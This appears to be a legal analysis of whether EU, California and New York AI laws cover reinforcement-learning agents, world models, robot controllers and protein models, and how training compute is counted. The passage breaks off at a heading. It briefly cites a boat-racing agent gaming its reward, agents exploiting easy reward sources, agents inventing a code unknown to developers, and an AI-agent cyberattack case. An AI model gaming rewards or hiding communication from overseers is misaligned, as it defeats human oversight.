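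The condition needs a limit on how much further training counts. With enough new data and computing power, an engineer could retrain almost any large neural network to do almost anything, so without a limit the condition would exclude almost none of them. A sensible limit is that the model must reuse most of what it has learned. One could measure this by comparing the cost of adapting the model with the cost of training one from scratch. If the two are similar, the original model has contributed very little.

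The agent easily passes this test, since after nearly five months of training it needs an hour to learn an unfamiliar machine. Neither legislature specified who must do the adapting or by what method, and a system that adapts itself is adaptable in the ordinary sense of the word. The agent's developer might object that "adaptable" refers to engineers fine-tuning a model, as it usually did in 2021, and not to an agent learning by itself, but the wording doesn't support this reading.

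A developer could also switch off learning before sale and forbid customers to modify the model, so the product would stay fixed. But the definition applies to the model, and the developer could still adapt the same trained network.

The word "distinctive" is probably not a problem, because a court would very likely read it as "distinct". Read literally, it would mean tasks with some special character, which makes little sense here. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection paraphrased the condition in July as "a variety of distinct tasks".

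### How a state court would approach the words

Courts in both states begin with the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, read in the context of the whole law, and try to give every word some effect. If the meaning is still unclear, they look at the law's purpose and history. California judges then often consult committee analyses. New York judges use similar material, such as sponsors' memoranda, and might also look at California's record, because New York's legislators copied their definitions from California.

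In its findings, the California Legislature described a broad purpose for the law, which was to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems. It named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as dangers. A general agent could plausibly cause loss of control without producing any language. New York's legislators also found that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, but they gave no examples.

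Section 5 of SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". A judge who found two reasonable readings of "data set" would therefore have a reason to prefer the one that covers a dangerous system. But the clause doesn't let a judge ignore a condition of the definition, so a narrow model remains outside the definition however dangerous it is. New York's new article has no such requirement.

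The penalties, however, favor a narrower reading. Courts traditionally read laws that impose punishment narrowly, so that people can work out in advance what the law requires. This rule is strongest in criminal law, and the penalties here are civil. Courts often read civil laws that protect the public broadly, even when those laws carry fines, so this argument probably wouldn't decide a case in California. It could matter more in New York, where the penalties for repeat violations are higher. Both laws also tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a judge could rule that the agent is a foundation model and still set a low penalty for a company that had misread an unclear definition in good faith.

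### The case for leaving the agent out

The developer's best argument is that the three conditions together describe one familiar kind of technology. In 2025, people in the field understood a foundation model as a model that a developer pre-trains on a large existing collection of data and then adapts. The committee described foundation models that way in both analyses, and its examples of frontier models were all language models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

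The compute rule seems to be based on the same sequence. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The agent had no preceding foundation model. The requirement to list supported languages also suggests that legislators expected every frontier model to support at least one.

The developer can then argue that a court shouldn't widen the definition if elected officials decided to start with a narrow group of models and widen it later. California's legislators acknowledged that models outside the law might become dangerous and that they might need to legislate again. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year. New York replaced the broader definition in its original act.

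This argument is reasonable, and its strongest support is the phrase "data set". The rest relies heavily on what legislators had in mind, but laws regularly apply to things legislators didn't imagine, and a list of examples from 2025 doesn't show that they meant to exclude everything else.

### The case for covering it

The Attorney General would start with the text, which does not require language, self-supervision or pre-training. Earlier definitions mentioned a training method, so the drafters could have included one here. The compute rule counts "the original training run" without restricting the training method, so a run that consists entirely of reinforcement learning qualifies. Five months of recorded experience across many kinds of work is a broad data set in any sense relevant to the law's purpose.

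The committee's examples of AI dangers include systems that aren't chatbots. In both analyses, its first example of loss of control is a reinforcement-learning agent that played a boat-racing video game. The agent learned to score more points by circling a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire than it could by finishing the race. On chemical weapons, the committee cited a drug-design system that generated 40,000 potential warfare agents within six hours after researchers modified it to reward toxicity. Both systems were too narrow to be foundation models, so the examples don't show that the definition covers every AI agent, but they make it hard to argue that the legislature was worried only about chatbots.

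The September analysis goes further and summarises a frontier model as "a model trained using 10²⁶ FLOP", omitting the three conditions. A summary can't remove conditions from a statute, but this one suggests that the committee saw the compute threshold as the main limit on who would be covered and gave the foundation-model test little thought. Legislators also left the test unchanged over the summer while rewriting much of the bill, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

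The case for coverage looks stronger in California. The agent clearly meets the conditions on output and adaptability, and the instruction to read the law liberally should help it meet the condition on data, which is in doubt. New York is a closer call because its courts would interpret the same three phrases without that instruction, and because the legislature had just narrowed the law by replacing "any AI model" with "foundation model". That change need not have been aimed at agents, though, since it would have an effect even if it excluded only very large weather models and other specialised systems.

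### Interpretations up to December 2026

Published commentary has mostly noted the uncertainty without resolving it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, writing on SB 53 in the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, calls all three phrases "under-defined" and predicts disputes over them. Bogen also points out that the definition misses narrower models that pose foreseeable harm. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026 (Ziosi et al., 2026), still treated which companies the law should cover as one of the design choices California faces at the start of implementation.

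No court or agency appears to have ruled on what "foundation model" means. The most prominent case so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over a cyberattack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still be part of the case. Even then, the parties would have little reason to dispute that OpenAI's models are foundation models.

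The same attack did lead an official to interpret another part of SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. This is a natural reading, because most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or large-scale damage. It also suggests that the office won't stretch the law's wording just because an event is alarming, which slightly favours the agent's developer.

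A dispute over another California law gives a rough idea of how courts treat vague terms. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, but LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. The AI company xAI challenged the law on constitutional grounds and asked a federal court to block it. The court refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision. Because the case concerns a different statute, it offers no guidance on what counts as a broad data set.

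The question may need an answer sooner in New York. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. DIGIT can adopt rules to implement the act, but until it adopts one that explains the definition, a company with a system like the agent will have to decide for itself whether to file.

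## Video, robot and biology models trained by self-supervision

The simulated agent differs from a language model in both what it produces and how it learned. Self-supervised models of video, robot movement and proteins are more similar to language models, because the main difference is the kind of data they learn from. If the Commission's output test treats such a model differently from a language model, the training method can't be the reason. The American phrase "data set" is also easier to apply to these models, because each learned from a stored collection of data.

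### World models that generate video

A generative world model produces video of what would happen next in a scene, often in response to a user's or a robot's actions. The chip company NVIDIA released one called Cosmos 3 in May 2026, in versions with 16 billion and 64 billion parameters. The part of the model that produces pictures, sound and movements starts from random noise and removes it step by step. NVIDIA's model card, *Cosmos 3* (2026), lists 767 million images, 348 million videos, 139 million audio samples and 8 million recordings of actions as training data for this part.

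According to the technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026), the larger version of the model was trained on nearly 20 trillion tokens, mostly small pieces of images and video. The rule of thumb for language models gives a rough estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP for this training. The estimate overstates the compute because each token passes through only part of the network, but it also omits the separate training of the part that handles text. The true total is certainly far above 10^23 FLOP and could be close to 10^25, where the EU's upper tier begins.

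Cosmos 3 is an easy case in Europe because it is partly a language system. It writes text and turns text into images and video, and any one of these outputs is enough to pass the Commission's output test. NVIDIA also promotes it as a "general-purpose backbone" for robots and vehicles, so it would be hard to argue that the model is narrow. Its open licence could exempt NVIDIA from some of the documentation duties, but not from having a copyright policy or publishing a summary of the training content.

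Genie 4, which Google announced in October 2026, is a better test of the Commission's rule. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes worlds that a user creates from text and image prompts and explores in real time. The model outputs these worlds as video, so the Commission would presume that it is general if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, which seems likely. It is less clear whether the model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, because it does much the same thing in uses as different as game design and robot training. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a law firm's guide, predicts litigation over generality and warns that the criterion may catch specialised systems whose makers hadn't thought of them as general-purpose.

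Google may not have to settle this yet. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers have access to Genie 4, so the Act's exception for research and prototyping may still apply.

Cosmos 3 meets all three conditions for a foundation model under California and New York law. It was trained on varied data, it was built to produce many kinds of output, and NVIDIA has already adapted it to several tasks. But it isn't a frontier model, because even a generous estimate of its compute is well below 10^26 operations.

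### Models that predict without generating

Meta's V-JEPA 2 also learned from video, but it can't generate images. Its encoder turns a clip into a representation, a long list of numbers that summarises what is happening. During training, a second network receives part of the clip and predicts the representation of the hidden part. It only has to capture what is predictable and useful, not details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" self-supervised learning. The survey reports that V-JEPA 2 identified the right movement 77.3% of the time on a standard test of motion understanding.

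*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how researchers adapted the model to control a robot arm by freezing the encoder and training a new predictor that also uses the robot's actions. The system predicts the representation that each possible action would lead to, without generating images of the future, and selects the actions that bring the robot closest to its goal.

V-JEPA 2 does not meet the output condition in the Commission's criterion, and with about a billion parameters in its largest version, it probably does not meet the compute condition either. Yet it would count as general under Recital 98, because it fits the recital's description of a general model almost perfectly. The Commission says its Guidelines build on that recital, but they start from the assumption that a model like V-JEPA 2 is not general.

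The statutory definition probably does not cover V-JEPA 2. A general-purpose model must be *capable of performing* many tasks, but this encoder produces numbers that only other software can use. It cannot label a video or move a robot arm until someone adds another component.

A much larger successor would be harder to dismiss. If Meta trained one with 10^25 FLOP and it could guide robots through unfamiliar kitchens, warehouses and building sites, the Commission would still start by assuming that it wasn't general. It would assume the opposite about a text-to-video model trained with a fiftieth of the compute, even if that model were good only for short advertising clips. Recital 99 of the EU AI Act may explain the difference, since its typical example is a model that generates content, and a predictive model generates none. Generators make a good standard example because they can generate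 content flexibly, but that has little to do with how many tasks a predictor can perform.

The distinction would also be easy to exploit. Engineers can train a decoder, a fairly small network that turns representations back into pictures, and let users steer it with text. The successor would pass the output test only with the decoder attached, although its learned representation of the world would be the same either way. A developer could therefore stay outside the rules by leaving the decoder out of the product.

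The state definitions fit predictive models better because they require only that a model be adaptable. It is unclear whether a representation counts as an output under them, since it can't influence an environment until other software uses it. But Meta designed V-JEPA 2's representations to be useful for many purposes, which is a reasonable meaning of general output. V-JEPA 2 is far too small to be a frontier model, but a successor trained with more than 10^26 operations might well be one.

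### Robot-control models and inherited status

Most current robot-control models start as vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Developers then fine-tune them to output movements instead. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) explains that the resulting model keeps much of what the original learned from the web. That knowledge helps because recordings of robots are scarce compared with web pages.

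GR00T 1.7, an open model for humanoid robots, has 3 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained it on about 32,000 hours of real recordings and 8,000 hours of simulation. Its vision-language component is a model that NVIDIA developed from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2*. An energy calculation in a copy of NVIDIA's model card for GR00T is based on 256 chips running for 120 hours. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, a reasonable guess for that hardware, the robot training took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate is very close to the Commission's threshold and excludes the earlier training on text and images.

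GR00T outputs movements, so it fails the output half of the criterion regardless of its compute. Under the Act's own definition, the difficulty is again how to count tasks, since folding a shirt, sorting parts and opening a door could all be one task called "manipulation". The definition also requires a model to perform tasks "competently", and a robot model may fail at some of them. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated robotics contest that used a control model from a different family than GR00T, but assigned 14 of the 100 tasks to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some tasks that the control model couldn't.

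Astra is a general-purpose model under any reading of the definition, and it remains one when connected to a robot. EU law would therefore clearly cover the model running that robot, while another robot doing the same chore could run on a model whose status is in doubt.

A robot-control model might also be covered because of the model it was made from, depending partly on who developed it. The European Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle. NVIDIA made a robot policy by further training the smaller version of its Cosmos 3 model on 350 hours of recordings from one type of robot arm. Cosmos 3 is a general-purpose model, so the policy would probably share that status, even though it only moves a single arm.

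This policy also shows how hard it is to define what a model "can" generate. NVIDIA trained it to predict video frames together with the arm's next movements. The policy can still produce video, but in use NVIDIA skips the step that makes the predicted frames viewable, because it takes time and the robot doesn't need it.

GR00T is different because NVIDIA built it on another company's model. Under the Guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens, which for a model with 2 billion parameters takes about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of that is 1.4 × 10^23. GR00T's robot training falls just short of this threshold, but the estimates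 are too rough to be sure that it does.

The rule has an odd effect on robotics because training on more robot data makes NVIDIA more likely to cross the one-third mark, while making the model less like the language model it came from. Crossing the mark helps identify the provider, but it shouldn't be decisive, because the modified model would still have to show significant generality.

No regulator appears to have ruled on a robot-control model. The closest official statement is from the European Commission's AI Act help desk, which expects an AI agent to "typically" contain a general-purpose AI model and to count as an AI system. If the same reasoning applied to robots, one running GR00T would be an AI system containing a general-purpose model. The help desk says it can't be more precise than "typically" because the Act doesn't define agents.

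GR00T's total compute, including the compute Alibaba used, is far below the American threshold. A robot model built on one of the largest language models could exceed that threshold with little robot training, because the original training run counts too. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If Google turned a frontier model into a robot controller, it would probably have to publish such a report. Google's best objection would be that a model that outputs only movements is no longer designed for generality of output.

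A robotics start-up that fine-tuned Google's model would be less likely to count as a frontier developer, because SB 53 defines the term by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up would have used very little. New York copied this part of the law too.

### The weather example

The Commission's Guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP "specifically for modelling weather patterns or physical systems". The model has ten times the compute required by the criterion for general-purpose models, but it fails the criterion because it can't produce language or turn text into pictures or video. This suggests that it isn't general-purpose. The Commission adds that *if* the model can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, this confirms that it isn't general-purpose.

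Because of that "if", the example excludes only non-language models that are also narrow. Without the condition, it would exclude nearly every world model and robot controller, since kitchens, ports and living cells are all physical systems.

Real weather models can be broader than the example suggests. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of data about the atmosphere and oceans. Its developers then adapted it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones. Recital 98, read literally, would make Aurora general. But all of these tasks are forecasts of air and water, so it would be strange to call the model general-purpose. The Commission is right to exclude this kind of model, and the American definitions should also exclude it, however large it is.

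### Protein and DNA models

Biology models are the hardest to classify because they can do many things within one science. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, described in *Science* in 2025, represents a protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape and function. In training, it learned to fill in whichever parts were hidden. A scientist can supply a fragment of a protein and keywords for the protein's intended function, and ESM3 proposes the rest.

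In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) concluded that ESM3 currently falls outside the EU rules, although they would like it to be covered. They found that it meets the condition on downstream systems, since other software can use its predictions to screen mutations or choose candidates for the laboratory. They found "significant generality" ambiguous. ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures, find sequences that fit a given structure, label a protein's function and help to redesign it. The Act does not specify whether these count as a wide range of distinct tasks or as parts of a single task, protein design.

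ESM3 comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Qureshi and colleagues assign 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion tokens to the smallest, but the usual rule of thumb gives only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for that version. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) assigns 10^24 FLOP to the largest version, which is much more plausible. The difference matters because only the smallest version is publicly available to download. It probably fails both the compute and output parts of the Commission's criterion, while the largest fails only the output part.

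Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, suggests that the largest version of ESM3 might also pass the output test. The Guidelines require a model to "generate language" without specifying human language, and ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot reads and writes words. This argument is unlikely to succeed. It would mean that a chess model also generates language, because chess has a written notation, yet the Commission treats the chess model in its example as failing the output test. The Commission's reasons for choosing language, such as its use in communication, also fit human language much better than proteins.

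Hopkins also argues from the exception for models that fail the criterion but are general anyway. This argument is much stronger, because it depends on what ESM3 can do. But Hopkins goes too far in proposing that even narrow biology models might qualify because scientists can chain them together, with one model designing a viral genome and another predicting how dangerous it would be. The definition applies to each model separately, and almost any program becomes more versatile when combined with others.

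Scientists and analysts already call models of this kind "general-purpose". Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and the DNA model Evo 2 in the same general-purpose category as the leading language models. But that category comes from a database of biology models, where "general" means general for biology, and legislators may have meant something different.

ESM3 was trained with about a hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold. The first catastrophic risk listed in SB 53 is expert-level help with a biological weapon, but the law covers such help only when a frontier model provides it.

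### Whether narrow scientific models should be covered

One argument for leaving scientific models out is that some of the duties fit them poorly. The Commission explains the copyright rules by noting that general-purpose models often train on vast amounts of text, images and video. Authors and photographers would learn very little from a summary of training data that consisted of satellite measurements or genomes. Compliance would also take money from research groups whose work is mostly beneficial. California's legislators named wildfire forecasting and climate science among the benefits of AI and wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

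Researchers also dispute the evidence that biology models are dangerous. Peppin et al. (2025) examined the claim that AI increases biological risk and, according to Qureshi and colleagues, consider today's biology tools unlikely to make a real attack easier. Qureshi and colleagues disagree. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and weren't tested in experiments.

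Hopkins argues that language models mainly help more people to attempt an attack, whereas biology models could make an attack far deadlier. EU law may therefore cover language models but miss the greater danger from biology models. The Commission can't solve this by placing a biology model in the upper tier, because only general-purpose models are eligible. In response to the worry about research, Hopkins points out that models developed solely for science are exempt and that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful commercial models.

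Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which gives some support to the view that biology models can qualify. But the mention would still serve a purpose if none did, because a language model might also learn to process DNA.

The case for excluding weather models from the definition of general-purpose AI is much stronger than the case for excluding ESM3, which is a closer call. A model's danger is a reason to regulate it but does not make it general, since a model that could only design deadly viruses would still be narrow. The Commission could defend treating the largest ESM3 model as general-purpose because it performs varied tasks, though the Commission's current guidance leans against doing so.

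### Verdicts

"Arguable" in the table means that a regulator could use the statute's wording to argue that the model is covered, but the developer would have a serious reply. The EU column applies Article 3(63) itself, so a model can be marked "arguable" there even if it fails the Commission's criterion. The last column assumes a version of the same system trained with more than 10^26 operations.

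| System | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Either state, if scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 (generative world model) | Covered | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| V-JEPA 2 (predictive video model) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Arguable |
| GR00T 1.7 (robot control) | Arguable | Outside | Outside | Arguable |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | Arguable | Outside | Outside | Arguable |
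| The Commission's weather model | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

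## Reinforcement-learning agents trained on their own experience

A reinforcement-learning agent can generate its own training data, whereas a protein model or a robot controller usually learns from data collected before training. Developers can use reinforcement learning to improve a language model or an agent built around an already trained model. They can also train an agent from scratch, in simulators or by self-play, where it competes against copies of itself. Agents trained from scratch are by far the hardest of these to classify.

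### Reinforcement learning on an existing model

A language model improved by reinforcement learning is still a language model, and all three laws cover it once it is large enough. California expressly counts the compute spent on reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only the compute used in the large initial training run, noting that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much and that the research linking compute to performance covered only pre-training. This was reasonable when later training was so small, but leading developers now use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. Even under this recommendation, the compute used to train an agent from scratch by reinforcement learning would count, because that training is the large initial run.

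An agent built around a pre-trained model is also fairly easy to classify, since the model keeps its legal status whatever software surrounds it. Classification is harder when a second company retrains the model. In the EU, that company becomes a provider if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For models below the upper tier, however, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into producing attempts for the model to learn from. A company could use more compute on those attempts than the original developer used for training and stay below the one-third threshold.

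### Agents that start from nothing

An agent trained from scratch begins with random weights, so its first actions are more or less random. A policy network assigns a probability to each possible action. Many designs add a value network, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. The training algorithm then makes actions that turn out better than the estimate more likely in similar situations, and those that turn out worse less likely. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than every earlier Go program by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data.

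At least two new companies want to take this approach far beyond games. The better known is Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up founded by David Silver, who used to lead reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. It has since hired three researchers who worked with Silver on AlphaStar, an agent that matched the best human players of the video game StarCraft II. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned system as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation. They work for Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, so they are a good source on what it intends to build, but their optimism is weak evidence that the plan will succeed.

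Ineffable could afford to train a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs about $2 an hour, that many operations would cost roughly $140 million. The company has already arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). However, investment doesn't count as revenue, so Ineffable would not have to publish a safety framework unless its sales passed $500 million a year.

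Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, has started a company called Oak Lab to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on only about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). If its hardware performed 10^12 operations per second per watt, roughly the rate of data-centre chips, the agent would need about 160 years to reach even 10^23 operations. It would therefore probably stay below every compute threshold in these laws, however capable it became.

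### The chess example with only one reason left

The closest example in the Guidelines to an agent trained from scratch is a model "trained specifically for playing chess or video games", using 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission excludes this model because it can't generate language or turn text into pictures or video, which indicates that it isn't general-purpose. If the model can also do only a narrow set of tasks, this confirms that it isn't general-purpose.

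The only remaining reason to exclude the simulated agent is its lack of language. That isn't enough, because paragraph 20 of the Guidelines allows for general models that fail the criterion. The chess example, like the weather example, excludes only models that are also narrow.

It is harder to say how varied an agent's tasks must be for it to count as general-purpose. The Commission treats chess and video games as one narrow set, yet video games can involve flying aircraft, running cities and trading goods. The words "trained specifically for" apply to a model whose purpose is to play games, whereas the simulated agent's developer used games as practice for other work. A sensible test would be whether the agent's skills carry over to tasks outside games. An agent that had mastered a thousand games but couldn't operate anything else would probably still be narrow.

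Developers in this field often have a general method but not a general model. DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but also learned each one from scratch. The definition in Article 3(63) applies to a model, and each of those networks was narrow. If Ineffable sold a hundred networks that could each do only one job, none of them would be general-purpose, however general the underlying algorithm was. The American definitions also apply to models, so the result under them should be the same unless a single network could be adapted to many of the jobs.

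DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) came closer to being a general model. It was a single network trained by reinforcement learning on a vast collection of computer-generated tasks, and it could then solve unfamiliar ones within minutes. But all the tasks involved moving around a simple three-dimensional world and handling objects, so a regulator could reasonably treat them as one activity. That would be much harder for a system that drove lorries, operated lathes and planned port schedules.

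An agent like this might eventually develop its own language, and Huang and Lin suggest that a superlearner could rediscover language. Suppose copies of the simulated agent invented a code to coordinate cranes. The code might serve all the purposes for which the Commission singled out language, but it wouldn't be text or speech in the ordinary sense, and the developer might not know it existed. The Commission would do better to classify the agent by what it can do than to look for a hidden code.

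A company could also keep its agent in-house and sell only the medicines or materials that the agent discovers. Under recital 97, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duties don't apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for third parties and don't affect people's rights. A company whose entire business was selling the agent's discoveries would struggle to meet the first condition. The legislators also wrote that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so the exception probably doesn't cover them. Keeping the agent in-house wouldn't exempt the company from California's law, because a developer becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model, whether or not it sells anything.

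### Whether experience is a data set

In California and New York, the simulated agent is a foundation model only if its developer trained it on "a broad data set". The developer would say that it used no data set, and could cite leading researchers in support. Constantin describes Sutton's long-held view that intelligence comes from experience gathered while an agent runs, rather than from a curated data set. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a summary of an interview with the two founders of Oak Lab, reports that they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". If leading researchers present learning from experience as an alternative to learning from data sets, a court might hesitate to treat the two as the same.

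The developer could also rely on how the training works. Some algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly. Others use each batch for a few updates and then delete it, so there may never be a time when anyone could copy the whole collection.

The Attorney General would start by arguing that the records an agent learns from are training data. For each update, the computer takes a batch of records in memory, usually of what the agent observed, what it did and what reward followed, and calculates how to change the weights. Together, these records are everything the agent learned from. Deleting them afterwards shouldn't matter, just as a language model would still have had training data if its developer had deleted each web page as soon as the model had learned from it.

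Other descriptions of the field support the Attorney General. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, defines data as "either supervised data or interactive environments". In recital 97, EU legislators included reinforcement learning among the ways of training a model on large amounts of data. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, a press release about its investment in Ineffable, contrasts the company's systems with ones trained only on "existing data". This promotional language is less helpful to the developer than it first appears, because it distinguishes old data from new data, and new data can still form a data set.

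The developer's reading could also give two equally dangerous networks different legal status, which a court would probably want to avoid. Suppose that the company saved every record from the agent's training and used the collection to train a second network with the same abilities. The second network could be a foundation model because it learned from a data set in the ordinary sense, but the original agent could not, because it learned from the same records as they arrived rather than after they were saved.

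The Attorney General has the stronger argument, that an agent's experience is a data set, but neither legislature has said so, and a judge who preferred the narrowest everyday meaning could disagree. Whether the data set is broad depends partly on how the agent behaves. An agent in a varied simulator might find an easy source of reward and spend months exploiting it, which would produce a narrow data set from a broad environment. Its developer couldn't be certain how broad the data set was until training was well under way. Self-play at a single game, such as Go, is a much simpler case, because the data set covers only that game however many times the agent plays it.

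### How to count an agent's compute

The European Commission offers developers two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in operations a second, and U is the average share of that peak that they achieve. The other formula is the usual rule of thumb for language models:

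C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the factor of six. A forward pass, in which the network turns an input into an output, takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four more.

An agent that generates its own experience also runs forward passes to choose its actions, each taking about 2 · P operations. The second formula omits these, so a developer who relied on it alone could badly underestimate the total.

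Whether those extra passes count in the EU depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 figure, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. For the 10^25 figure, developers must count cumulative compute, which legislators defined in recital 111 to include activities intended to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

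Under an annex to the Commission's Guidelines, developers must count the compute for forward passes that generate synthetic data, including data they discard, if the data isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because it needed them all to find the ten. Developers need not count compute for safety tests, for failed experiments in generating synthetic data, or for training auxiliary models such as value functions and reward models (networks that score an agent's behaviour).

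A hypothetical agent, much smaller than the simulated one, shows how much these rules matter. It has 50 billion parameters and learns from 10^13 steps of experience, so its parameter updates take 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company gets that experience by generating 9 × 10^13 steps through self-play and discarding those that would teach the agent little. At 10^11 FLOP a step, self-play takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware formula gives the same figure for 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 30% of that speed for about 35 days. Training a separate value network takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

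| Part of the invented training run | FLOP | EU, 10^23 figure | EU, 10^25 figure | State laws, 10^26 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | 3 × 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Self-play | 9 × 10^24 | Does not count | Counts | Probably counts |
| Value network | 2 × 10^24 | Does not count | Does not count | Probably counts |
| Total | | 3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Above the figure? | | Yes | Yes | No |

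The agent passes 10^25 only because self-play and discarded samples both count. If the company counted just the steps it kept, the total would be 4 × 10^24. The Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly estimated 9.5 × 10^24 would be within that margin, and its estimate would put the agent below the threshold.

The company would probably have to count the compute used for self-play, even if it argued, based on Sutton's distinction between experience and synthetic data, that self-play isn't synthetic data. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the agent would have no capabilities without self-play.

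Publishing the self-play records might work better. The Commission doesn't require developers to count compute for publicly accessible synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project, already publishes the games its networks learn from. If the invented company did the same, its compute count could fall to 3 × 10^24. The Commission could reply that the company knows which data it generated, so the reason for the exemption doesn't apply. But the company could rely on the exemption's literal wording. The Commission should probably close this gap.

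The exemption for value networks is also less clear when the value estimate and the policy share a network. The invented agent has a separate value network, but AlphaGo Zero used a single network to produce both the move probabilities and the value estimate, so training the value estimate also changed weights that the policy used. The Commission wants developers to include compute that directly updates the model, but it exempts auxiliary models even when they are the same as the main model. These instructions conflict for a shared network.

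Simulators also do arithmetic, for example to calculate how a crane swings, and it is unclear whether this counts as training compute. The Commission's general rule seems to cover it, since the agent learns from the results, but the specific rule on synthetic data mentions only forward passes, which a conventional physics engine doesn't make. The state laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so they could also include the integer arithmetic that many game programs use.

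The legislatures in California and New York didn't list any exemptions. They require developers to count computing for "the original training run", which most naturally includes self-play and a value network trained alongside the agent. Even with both included, the invented agent uses only about a seventh of the 10^26 operations needed to reach the threshold. If the company made every part of the run eight times larger, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 without the value network and 1.12 × 10^26 with it. Whether the agent met the threshold would then depend on whether the value network counts, which neither legislature addressed.

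### How much compute real self-play systems used

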